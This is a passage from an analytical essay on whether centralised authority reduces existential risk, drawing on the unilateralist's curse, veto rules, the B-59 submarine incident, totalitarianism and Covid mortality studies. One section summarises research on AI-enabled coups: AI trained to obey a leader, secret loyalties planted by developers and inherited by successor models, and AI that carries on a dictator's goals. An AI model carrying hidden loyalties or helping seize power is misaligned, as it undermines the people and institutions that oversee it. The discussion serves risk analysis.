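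Reviewers are likely to share mistakes when they rely on the same intelligence report, belong to the same party or fear the same enemy. If one party controls all three branches of government, they may provide much less protection than the constitution suggests. Rival states with their own scientists may be more independent. But if governments are more likely to agree than independent reviewers would be, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

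### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, expecting that they "could do little harm". Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the episode to illustrate how, when many people can each take a step that affects everyone, the person who has the highest opinion of it decides whether it happens.

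In their model, several actors all want to act only if an initiative's true value is positive, but none of them knows that value. Each estimates it with a random error, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the true value is −1, each actor has about a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the initiative worthwhile. The chance that at least one of *N* actors makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 50% for four actors, 58% for five and 97% for 20.

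Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, and the estimates are correct on average. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which rises as more actors make estimates. More obvious harm weakens the effect but does not remove it. With a true value of −2, the chance that at least one of 20 actors goes ahead is 37%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors who care about the common good become less willing to act alone, until the bias disappears. They might start by sharing their information and reasoning, but this will not always produce agreement, and it may be impossible when the information is itself dangerous, such as a recipe for a lethal pathogen.

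An actor can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision to go ahead matters only if everyone else holds back, so it should estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that its own initial estimate is the highest in the group. If true values also follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one, an actor should require an initial estimate above 0.54 when two can act, and above 1 when four can. Few people could do this calculation in practice, because they rarely know how many others could act or how everyone's errors are distributed.

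The simplest remedy is to defer to a law, a vote or, where no vote is possible, a guess about how a vote would go. If any of the five actors can act alone, an initiative worth −1 goes ahead 58% of the time. That falls to 16% if the tallest actor decides for all of them, a deliberately silly rule that Bostrom and colleagues use as an illustration, and to 3% under a majority vote. The curse is therefore a reason not to let individuals make dangerous decisions alone, but it doesn't particularly support giving all those decisions to one person.

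In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

A vote requires a decision about who should take part. If only those capable of taking the step can vote, two enthusiasts could outvote one colleague, and the millions of people who would bear the consequences would have no say. Anyone who could have developed the capability but thought it too dangerous would also be excluded. A vote among laboratories able to make mirror bacteria, for example, would leave out those that had avoided the field for safety's sake.

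### The good that mavericks have done

Unilateral action has often turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed releasing them, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had deferred to the majority. Scientists and dissidents have also done much good by defying their contemporaries.

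Bostrom and colleagues reply to this objection that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have voted for the leak. They add that the curse may once have been useful because it offset strong pressure to conform. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so that pressure is weaker and the curse may do more damage.

None of these replies shows how often mavericks have been right. Even a good average record would not be enough to justify unilateral action on existential risks. If Ellsberg had been wrong, the United States would have recovered from a damaging leak. Releasing a self-spreading organism by mistake might leave nobody able to correct the error. Past cases of successful defiance are a reason to tolerate unilateral action when others can repair the damage, but in the cases discussed here they may not be able to.

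The physicist Joseph Rotblat is harder to classify. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British atomic project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

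### When the most pessimistic actor decides

The same mathematics applies in reverse when everyone has to agree, because the decision then depends on the lowest estimate. If an initiative is worth +1 and any of five well-meaning actors can stop it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will misjudge it and block it. With 20 actors, the chance is 97%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if every object in the world weeps for him. Everything weeps except one giantess, so Baldr remains in the underworld.

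The paper's modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft condemning Israeli settlements in Palestinian territory, arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks. Such a justification may be sincere or may conceal a national interest. The model covers only sincere mistakes, so it probably understates how often good resolutions fail.

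An actor about to use a veto can correct for the bias in the same way as an actor about to go ahead. In the earlier example, a reviewer's veto changes the outcome only if the other two have approved. If half of all measures are good, a lone objector is wrong 67% of the time, and should give way unless a bad measure would do more than twice as much harm as a good one would do good. But this assumes the reviewers are independent. If the other two relied on the same faulty report, the objector may be the only one who has really checked.

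So vetoes do not always favour caution. They favour whatever happens when the vote fails.

### What happens if nobody agrees

Gridlock protects people when a dangerous step needs collective approval, but not when the step will happen unless the group agrees to stop it. Suppose the three reviewers are judging experiments on dangerous pathogens. The law might forbid each experiment until they approve it, or permit each one until they approve a ban. If they judge bans as accurately as everything else, the results are as follows.

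| What the law requires | Dangerous experiments that go ahead | Harmless experiments that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve the experiment | 3% | 51% |
| All three must approve a ban | 49% | 97% |
| Two of three must approve the experiment | 22% | 90% |
| Two of three must approve a ban | 10% | 78% |

The same three people with vetoes stop nearly all the dangerous experiments if the law forbids them by default, but about half if the law allows them. Under majority rule the default matters much less. Someone who defends vetoes as a safeguard therefore has to show that the law already forbids the dangerous step. No law can forbid a natural danger. An asteroid on course for the Earth will hit unless people deflect it, so a veto over deflecting it can only make the impact more likely.

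The safe default in the first row also stops half of the harmless experiments, some of which might have led to vaccines that reduce existential risk. That loss seems acceptable for the few kinds of work that could do irreversible harm, but not for research in general.

#### A ban on a pathogen experiment

The American ban on federal funding for mirror bacteria leaves privately funded laboratories free to create them unless Congress passes a law. Anyone in Washington with the power to block such a law can therefore keep this work legal.

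Vetoes within countries also leave the problem between countries unsolved. If 20 countries each required three approvals, and all the reviewers judged independently, each country would approve a given dangerous experiment about 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one would approve it would be 42%. Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national laws creates a new unilateralist situation between nations.

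#### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance by releasing sulphate particles high in the atmosphere. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that any of the 20 most technologically advanced countries could do it. In their scenario, 19 countries decide against it, but the last goes ahead and the average temperature falls by almost 1°C.

A single veto would stop a reckless country if a treaty already prohibited any release without the consent of all 20 countries, but vetoing such a treaty during negotiations would leave that country free to act. A consent rule could also do harm if warming became so dangerous that blocking a release was the greater mistake.

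A veto over solar geoengineering guards against a sudden change to the climate before the first release of particles, but it could cause one after the programme has run for many years. The particles fall out of the atmosphere within a year or two, so stopping after decades of use would very quickly bring back the warming they had hidden. If the programme needed unanimous renewal every year, one country could cause this shock by voting no.

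#### The release of a new technology

Gene drives cause nearly all of an organism's offspring to inherit an altered gene, instead of the usual half. They could stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but they could also damage wild populations or be used for sabotage. A regulator can forbid anyone to release the insects without approval, so a veto can prevent a harmful release. Publication of the method is harder to control, because researchers do not usually need permission to publish and no later decision can undo publication.

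In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb works because they thought nuclear secrecy kept policy from public scrutiny. A court blocked the magazine from publishing its article in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the article was then published. Blocking one publisher achieved little because another could still print the information.

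The makers of most new technologies may sell them until a law forbids it, so gridlock in a legislature usually favours release. The law that Dario Amodei has outlined for AI would let the government block a dangerous model. Much would depend on what happened if officials could not decide in time. The developer might have to keep the model in the laboratory until they did, or might be free to release it once a deadline passed.

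#### A nuclear launch

Vetoes should help most clearly with nuclear launches, because the weapons stay unused unless somebody orders a launch. The historian Sergey Radchenko, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, considers unauthorised launches practically unthinkable today, so a strike would require a deliberate choice by a country's commander-in-chief. Subordinates therefore cannot easily act alone, but the commander-in-chief may be able to. In the United States, nobody can legally veto the president's order.

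Requiring a second person's consent to a nuclear launch would make a mistaken launch less likely. An enemy might attack if it expected this requirement to stall the response, but applying it only to first use would mostly avoid this problem. A veto inside one of the nine nuclear-armed states would still not restrain the other eight.

### The officer on submarine B-59

The most famous example of a veto that may have averted disaster comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American sailors were using practice depth charges to try to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, the temperature inside was above 45°C, and it had lost contact with Moscow.

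In the best-known version, which Arms Control Wonk (2010) recounts with a caution about oral history, three officers voted on whether to fire the torpedo. They had agreed to fire only if all three approved. Two were in favour and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was against. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, this would be a committee that requires unanimity, in which one correct refusal overrode two mistaken approvals.

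The evidence for a vote is poor. The original story comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, and he doesn't mention one. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes the captain, Valentin Savitsky, summoning the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordering him to make it ready. "We will die, but we will sink them all," Savitsky shouted. Then he controlled his temper, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

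The National Security Archive (2022) gives a different account, based largely on an interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade. On this account, B-59 had already surfaced, at night, when low-flying American aircraft with searchlights and cannon fire convinced Savitsky that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, so he called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the torpedo officer, whereas in Orlov's version Savitsky gave it to him directly. None of the witnesses who say that Savitsky gave the order saw the exchange on the tower, and Ketov was not aboard.

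Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, at a conference in Moscow in 1997. In the speech, published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he claimed no credit and described no dispute over a launch. He said that the searchlights had blinded the captain, who briefly could not give orders, and that by the time the captain could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. He added that the captain might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, after which nobody would have asked whether the shots had been aimed at them. Arkhipov had reasons to play the story down, since he resented the newspaper article that had revealed it and thought it was meant to discredit the Soviet armed forces.

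Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, report that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Orlov himself thought an accident was a greater danger than a deliberate launch. Radchenko calls the evidence contradictory oral history and agrees with another historian that the chance of nuclear war from the incident was "exceedingly small". Serhii Plokhy, however, writes in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think* that sheer luck saved the world during the crisis.

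It is also unclear whether Arkhipov had a formal veto. Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the National Security Archive's Russian programmes, says that two other officers would have had to confirm any order to launch. If so, the rule might have stopped Savitsky even if Arkhipov had not calmed him. On Ketov's account, the rule was never tested, and a second officer watching and a crowded stairway helped prevent a launch. On either account, the torpedo would not be launched unless several people acted, so a few moments of confusion made a launch less likely. If the torpedo had been set to fire unless the officers agreed to stop it, the same confusion could have been fatal.

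Other events that day show what can happen without such a barrier. A lieutenant on one of the American destroyers later said that his crew, who resented being limited to practice charges, had packed live hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes so that they would explode beside the submarine's hull. Two Soviet generals in Cuba had an American spy plane shot down on their own initiative. The American joint chiefs of staff took this for a deliberate escalation by Moscow and recommended air strikes followed by an invasion, unaware that nuclear warheads were already on the island. President Kennedy refused. His refusal is much better documented than Arkhipov's and may have mattered more, but Kennedy was at the top of the chain of command.

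## Concentrated power as an existential risk

When President Kennedy refused to bomb Cuba, the world's safety depended on the judgement of one man, and someone more reckless could have held the same office. Premise 5 is that a more concentrated authority would prevent more existential risk than it creates. Some of the risk it creates is that a bad ruler could one day hold that authority and be impossible to remove.

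### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008). Caplan thinks they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. They used the rest to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers, and to imprison or kill those who would not or could not change.

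Most of these regimes did not last long. Hitler's fell after 12 years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. In extracts from the chapter published on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is bound to be brief or humanity has been lucky. If it was luck, later rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

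Caplan starts from how totalitarian regimes ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany and drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia. Regimes that escaped defeat softened when a leader died and the successor was less committed, as when Nikita Khrushchev dismantled much of Stalin's system. Successors lost faith partly because they knew people in freer countries lived better. A regime could raise its future leaders in ignorance of the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals.

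A world government would have no rivals to invade it and no freer country for its subjects to envy, and it could easily keep its future leaders ignorant. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger. He also warns about technology that solves the problem of succession, such as drugs that greatly prolong a ruler's life, which he considers the main technological danger. *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* quotes his suggestion that a regime might also defend itself with genetic tests, because political orientation is partly inherited.

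North Korea does not fit this account well. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, with a much richer and freer country just across the border. A totalitarian regime can therefore survive succession and the example of a better-off neighbour for a long time without ruling the world. But totalitarian rule has left North Korea far too poor to dominate its neighbours, as Caplan's argument predicts.

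### What the estimates are worth

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, quotes Caplan's estimates of the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
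| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they wish | 3% |
| The same screening exists, but governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

The estimate is 250 times higher if the number of countries falls to one (25%) than if it does not fall at all (0.1%). Much of this difference is true by definition, which makes it a weaker argument against world government than it looks. A single government can hardly rule the world while there are still as many independent countries as there are today, so the 0.1% could not have been much higher. The 25% also includes futures in which a totalitarian state conquers everyone else. In those futures tyranny causes the unification, so the figure does not show how likely a world government founded by democracies would be to become tyrannical.

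Caplan also seems to think unification is unlikely. If there were more than a 20% chance that only one country would remain, that possibility alone would push the overall estimate above 5%.

Very little evidence supports any of these numbers. No world government has ever existed, and the few totalitarian regimes Caplan reasons from all had rivals. On Econlib he acknowledges the "complexity and guesswork" and says he has never lost a night's sleep worrying that campaigns against global warming or asteroids will end in totalitarianism.

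80,000 Hours roughly estimates that, over about the next century, there is a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone will then attempt it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. The combined chance is about 0.3%. 80,000 Hours says that the chance of success could be much higher or lower than 5%. At 50%, the total would be about 3%. If the risk were constant, Caplan's 5% over a thousand years would be about 0.5% a century, but both figures are guesses about somewhat different outcomes, so their similarity is little evidence for either.

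A thousand-year tyranny is not always an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord, quoted in an older version of the 80,000 Hours profile, says it depends on humanity's prospects when the tyranny ends. If people can still achieve everything they could have achieved before it, he calls the period a dark age. A shorter tyranny could be an existential catastrophe if it left humanity more likely to collapse than to recover.

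### Nowhere to go and nothing to compare

In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the law professor Ilya Somin opposes world government because nobody could leave it. This objection would apply even if the government never became totalitarian. Somin favours a strong presumption of open borders and regards nationalism as one of the great evils of the modern world, so he is not defending national sovereignty for its own sake. He values the ability to "vote with your feet" because people who emigrate decide which government they will live under, and so have a strong reason to learn about it first. Voters have little reason to study the issues, since a single ballot almost never decides an election.

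This loss would be smaller than it sounds, because many people cannot emigrate now. Oppressive governments often prevent their subjects from leaving, and richer countries turn most would-be migrants away. Somin accepts that a world government might remove barriers to movement between its regions, though he points out that many governments restrict movement within their own borders. But no region would be safe for people fleeing persecution by the world government itself.

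Separate countries also reveal one another's mistakes. Somin argues that the West's example helped end communism in Eastern Europe, and thinks that Spain and Portugal's turn to democracy probably encouraged Latin America's. A world government that adopted a bad policy everywhere would have no such example to learn from, and it could make this error without malice. Bostrom concedes in his own paper that a world government could be a single point of failure. A world government that let its regions try different policies would keep some of the benefit, but it could end any experiment that embarrassed it.

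Somin thinks governments have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945 largely because they feared retaliation. A world government with a monopoly on the weapons would have no such fear, and a tyrant in charge of it might destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others.

### One world government or one unchecked state

Some of these dangers arise only if a single government rules everyone. Others arise whenever a powerful ruler escapes domestic checks.

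| Danger | World government with internal checks | Unchecked ruler of one powerful state |
|---|---|---|
| No foreign power could overthrow a tyrant | Yes, if a tyrant took over | Only if the state dominated all others |
| People have nowhere to flee | Yes | Only if they cannot get out or other countries refuse them |
| No other country can show that a policy is failing | Yes | No, though the ruler may censor the news |
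| One person can start a war or imprison opponents at will | Not while the checks last | Yes |

Caplan's and Somin's main arguments concern the first three rows. They are reasons to oppose world government, but not to oppose stronger courts or legislatures. The danger in the last row already exists, and keeping two hundred separate countries does not remove it.

80,000 Hours thinks the capture of a great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Rulers who entrenched themselves in one large country could oppress a substantial share of humanity indefinitely, but this would be an existential catastrophe only if they also came to control or ruin the rest of the world.

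### Rulers who need fewer people

Every ruler so far has depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can stall, and workers can strike. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), by Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, explains how AI could remove this check. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. It continued after the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but a mass walkout would have stopped it. A small group that could do the same work with AI systems would not have to convince anyone else that it was right.

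Hadshar has also written about AI-enabled coups with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, and the profile describes three ways in which someone might gain control of enough military AI to seize a government:

- The armed forces might train their systems to obey a particular leader instead of the law.
- Developers might give systems a secret loyalty to a person or small group, and those systems might pass it on when they helped to build their successors.
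- A country or company with much better hackers than everyone else might take over many military systems at once, or disable them.

Small groups of soldiers have seized power without AI. Hadshar cites coups by 60 troops in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. The plotters succeeded because the rest of the army did not stop them. A soldier's ability to refuse is therefore a weak check unless many soldiers refuse together. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where plotters can expect widespread refusal, so AI could make the greatest difference in the countries that now seem safest.

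Automation might also weaken civilian resistance. Governments have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated, because such people are more productive and pay more tax. If AI companies provided most of a government's revenue and machines did most of the work, that reason would disappear, and a general strike would do the rulers very little harm. People might also find it harder to organise if they relied on AI advisers for information and those advisers were biased towards the companies that provided them.

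AI might even solve the problem of succession. A dictator could instruct an AI system to keep pursuing their goals after they die, and 80,000 Hours suggests that multiple copies and error-correcting software could keep those goals from changing. If AI also gave the dictator's country an overwhelming military lead, the dictator would have escaped the main threats that ended earlier regimes, without anyone having founded a world government.

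All this is speculative, and Hadshar gives several reasons why power might stay dispersed. The leading developer's advantage might be small or temporary, so competitors could catch up. Would-be dictators might worry that their AI systems would turn on them. Almost everyone, including most people who are powerful now, would lose if a small group took over, so they have good reason to resist while they still can.

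Concentrated control of AI could also reduce other dangers. A sole developer would have less reason to neglect safety because it would have no competitors. A dominant country would have no rival great power to fight, and fewer people would have access to systems that could help them make biological weapons. But the struggle to become the sole developer or dominant country could first make each of these dangers worse.

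Hadshar considers the possibility that completely secure rulers would have less reason to repress people. Caplan's history counts against this. If totalitarian governments committed most of their atrocities to remake human nature rather than to protect themselves, greater security would only have left them freer to continue.

Premise 5 concerns the risk that a central authority would add, so a test of it should exclude the risk of tyranny that exists without one. An authority that checked military AI for secret loyalties might prevent a takeover in a powerful state, but it might also be used to seize power, so it could raise or lower the overall risk of tyranny.

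### When the response does the damage

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise scholars of existential risk for neglecting response risk, the harm that measures against a danger can cause. They take the idea from climate science and disaster research, where a full assessment covers the following:

- the hazard itself
- people's exposure to it
- their vulnerability
- the consequences of their response

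Solar geoengineering may pose no direct threat of global catastrophe. But if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption stopped it for long enough, the survivors would also face rapid warming.

The Manhattan Project is an example of response risk. Fear of a German bomb helped to start it, but Germany never came close to building one, and nuclear weapons have threatened everyone since. Caplan sees fascism and communism similarly, as movements whose followers believed that only great sacrifices could save the world from grave danger. He also claims that countries which "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich through gradual growth, while many that waged "total war" on it starved. China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced collectivisation and industrialisation that caused an enormous famine, fits the second half of this claim.

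Caplan concludes that people underrate moderation and inaction. But his examples do not include smallpox eradication or the ozone treaty. In both cases, inaction would have been far worse, and the response created no tyranny.

The kind of response a danger requires therefore matters. Cremer and Kemp complain that many scholars dismiss bans on dangerous technologies as infeasible and prefer to develop protective technologies first. They cite the 1976 convention against using environmental modification as a weapon as evidence that bans can work. The United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and the convention seems to have discouraged further such research. It did so without a world police force, perhaps because weather weapons had not proved very useful. A ban on a technology that gave its owner a decisive military advantage would need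 much stronger enforcement, which would bring back the response risk that worries Cremer and Kemp.

### Whether a limited authority would stay limited

Defenders of a central authority can reply that it does not have to govern everything. The ozone treaty's members can bind a minority that votes against them, but they have not used this power as a step towards world government. Somin himself praises the World Trade Organization for reducing protectionism without becoming an embryonic world government.

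These bodies have stayed narrow partly because they have very little force of their own. Neither has an army, and a member that defies them faces trade measures at worst. An authority able to close a laboratory in China or the United States against the government's wishes would need far more power, and it could use most of that power equally well for other purposes. If it could defeat a great power's army to stop the creation of mirror bacteria, it could also do so to impose a tax. Somin warns that strong international institutions can gradually become a world state without being called one, which may make voters slower to object.

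The danger also depends on which tools the authority uses. Inspectors looking for the specialised equipment needed to make mirror bacteria would learn little about anyone's politics, but a system that watched everybody for signs of a home-made weapon would also be ideal for finding dissidents. The reply is therefore fairly good for a technology that requires rare materials or large facilities, but much weaker for Bostrom's worst case, in which almost anyone could cause mass destruction.

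Somin prefers cooperation between a few major powers. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most of the world's greenhouse gases, so they could greatly reduce emissions even if other countries did nothing. Each is also large enough to know that its refusal might wreck the agreement. This avoids a world state, but mirror bacteria could still come from a country outside the agreement. The major powers' ability to coerce that country would itself be a modest concentration of power.

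### Federations under pressure

A world government could divide its powers between a centre and its regions, as Daniel Deudney proposes. Somin doubts that such a division would last. The central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, and constitutional limits tend to weaken in crises that seem to require central action.

This record is less alarming than Somin makes it sound, because none of the three countries became a dictatorship. Their central governments grew, but elections, courts and regional governments survived, which suggests that a federation can become more centralised than it was designed to be and still stay free. But all three had free neighbours or allies and long experience of representative government, whereas much of the world's population has lived under democracy only briefly or not at all.

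A world federation would have no foreign wars to drive centralisation, but the emergencies it was created to handle could have the same effect.

Even a small annual risk adds up. If a democratic world government had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance that it would become one within a century would be about 63%. Somin gives this figure as 37%, but that is roughly the chance that it would remain a democracy throughout.

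A fall into dictatorship matters less if people can recover from it. If democracies had a 1% chance of falling each year and dictatorships had a 5% chance of ending, the world would be democratic about 83% of the time in the long run. If the absence of rival states reduced the chance of recovery to 0.1% a year, as Caplan's argument suggests it might, the world would be democratic only about 9% of the time. A better constitution would then have to cut the annual chance of a fall from 1% to 0.02% to bring the figure back to 83%.

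These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate why the survival of national federations is limited evidence about a world federation. When a country's constitution fails, foreign pressure and examples can help its people restore freedom, but a world federation would have to rely on its own institutions.

### Tyranny after a catastrophe

Leaving power decentralised may also lead to tyranny, if it allows disasters. Fascist and communist movements took advantage of crises to seize power in Germany, Italy and Russia. Survivors of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might likewise accept surveillance they would once have rejected, and any ruler who promised order.

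The historical cases support only part of this reply. Crises helped tyrants take over individual countries, but other countries remained to defeat them, compete with them or shelter their victims. Decentralised power did not prevent Hitler from ruling Germany, but it helped limit his rule to 12 years. If democracy collapsed in a similar way inside a world government, there would be no outside power to reverse it.

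However, a future catastrophe might leave fewer such countries. It could destroy some free states and frighten others into emergency rule, while the least damaged great power used advanced AI to dominate the rest. In that case, a central authority that prevented the catastrophe would also prevent a tyranny, and premise 5 should count both benefits. This argument applies only to disasters that people survive, since extinction would leave nobody to rule.

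## Whether concentrated authority acts faster and better in emergencies

Premise 4 is that a more concentrated authority would adopt the right measure sooner. No world authority has ever faced an emergency, so the best available evidence comes from comparing states whose rulers face few checks with those whose rulers face many. Covid-19 allows the largest comparison, because the same virus reached almost every country within months.

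Most studies of Covid compare democracies with autocracies, which does not quite test premise 4. Their indices mainly measure whether elections are free and fair, but authority can be concentrated even in a democracy. Britain, for example, can have a single veto player.

### How quickly governments acted

When infections double every three days, a government that waits a week faces about five times as many. In *Rights and Deaths*, Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020) examined when governments closed schools, banned public meetings, ordered lockdowns and shut workplaces. Democracies acted more slowly than autocracies, and the most solidly democratic countries were particularly slow. Cheibub and colleagues conclude that governments find it hard to infringe well-entrenched rights. But many democracies took the same measures once the threat of death became severe enough, and some moved much sooner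 than others for reasons the study could not explain.

The delay may have been short. The review *COVID-19 and democracy* describes a study by Chiplunkar and Das, who found that non-democracies had stricter policies before their first case. Within a week of their first case, democracies had caught up on containment and moved ahead on health policies. Other researchers tracked eleven measures in 186 countries, from stay-at-home orders to debt relief, and found almost no difference in speed after allowing for national income, the effectiveness of government and the spread of infection.

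On this evidence, autocracies were at most somewhat quicker to act, mainly before the virus had arrived. This still lends some support to premise 4, because governments would have to act before the first case if the danger were a mirror bacterium that nobody could contain after its release.

### Deaths reported and deaths hidden

Acting sooner seemed at first to have saved lives. Cepaluni, Dorsch and Branyiczki, summarising their work on the website Transforming Society, reported that among 106 countries, the more democratic ones had higher death rates during the first 100 days of the pandemic. Results like this led to talk of an "autocratic advantage", but many of the studies behind it relied on governments' own death counts.

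Researchers can check those reports against excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected from earlier years. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) did this using The Economist's estimates up to September 2021. The table gives average deaths per 100,000 people, and the last column is the sum of the first two.

| | Officially reported | Estimated but not reported | Estimated total |
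|---|---|---|---|
| 91 more democratic countries | 116 | 51 | 167 |
| 81 more autocratic countries | 39 | 152 | 191 |

Democracies reported three times as many Covid-19 deaths as autocracies, but probably had slightly fewer actual deaths. Knutsen and Kolvani found no clear relationship between democracy and excess deaths after allowing for income, age, life expectancy and population.

*Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) found that autocracies had lower Covid death rates than democracies only in official figures. It used World Health Organization estimates for March 2020 to December 2021, which were most reliable for the 93 countries that published their total deaths. Among these, the most autocratic countries under-reported Covid deaths by 12.7 per 100,000 people a month more than the most democratic. In a country of 50 million, that would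 be 6,350 more unreported deaths a month. Excess deaths were lower in democracies, but the difference was only weakly significant, and it was not significant in a larger group of 158 countries that included modelled figures.

Roughly half of the 134 governments studied in *Manipulation of information in times of crisis* (Karlinsky and Shayo, 2026) misreported their Covid deaths. The countries reported 5.08 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, while the true number was about 12.47 million. Some governments may have missed deaths because they did little testing, but Karlinsky and Shayo argue that most misreporting had other causes. Misreporting was more common where governments faced fewer social and institutional constraints, but also where they held elections during the period. Elections may therefore give governments a reason to hide deaths, while independent institutions may make this harder.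 Karlinsky and Shayo do not claim to have proved cause and effect, according to Gizmodo's *Roughly half the world's governments underestimated Covid deaths by the millions*, and they note that some officials may have refused to count ambiguous cases.

Excess deaths are an imperfect measure too. They include people who died of other illnesses because hospitals were full, and they fall when lockdowns prevent influenza and road accidents. New Zealand and Norway had fewer deaths than expected. Many poor countries do not register deaths reliably, so The Economist estimated their excess deaths from 121 indicators. A few of these describe the political system, which could distort comparisons between political systems.

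### Wealth, age and competent officials

Democracies also differ from autocracies in ways that affect a pandemic but have little to do with who holds veto power. They tend to be richer, more urban and more open to travel, so the virus may have spread in them sooner. They also tend to have more old people, who were more likely to die from it. Statisticians call such factors confounders and try to compare countries that are alike in these respects. But adjusting for too much can also mislead. Democracies spend more on public health, so a study that compares only countries with equal numbers of doctors will miss lives saved because democracies trained more doctors.

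Another difficulty is separating the effect of democracy from the effects of competent government and public trust. The largest reported benefit of democracy comes from *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024), which compared 80 countries in 2020. Each extra point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million people, against an average of 923. But only ten of the countries were authoritarian, and the index covers much more than democracy in the usual sense. An extra point on its component for elections and pluralism was associated with only 76 fewer deaths per million, compared with 203 for how well the government functions and 327 for political culture, which includes public support for democratic institutions. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from competence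 and trust.

Knutsen and Kolvani separated democracy from state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its policies, which they measured mainly by whether officials follow rules impartially. Moving from the bottom of that scale to the top was associated with about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people, more than the average total in either group of countries. More democracy was associated with fewer deaths in states with roughly the administrative capacity of Mexico or Poland, or higher, but possibly with slightly more deaths in the least capable states. Capacity made no clear difference in the most autocratic countries.

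These results are correlations, but they weaken the idea that a ruler needs freedom from checks to get things done. Officials who apply rules impartially are useful in an emergency, and a leader who can override every rule may find it hard to keep such officials. A world authority would have the more basic problem of working through local officials in countries where the administration is weak.

### Federal and unitary states

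In a federal state, the regions hold powers that the central government cannot simply take back, while in a unitary state the central government can overrule them. In a comparison of up to 113 countries, federal countries had somewhat more difficulty with Covid than unitary ones, as one would expect if coordination matters. But giving regions more money or administrative power had no consistent effect.

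*Decentralisation, unfunded mandates, and the regional response to the COVID-19 pandemic* covers 445 regions in 26 mostly rich countries. Excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 were higher where regional governments had duties without the money to perform them. Once the analysis allowed for this mismatch, neither political nor fiscal decentralisation made a significant difference. A unitary state could create the same problem by ordering local hospitals to do work without funding it.

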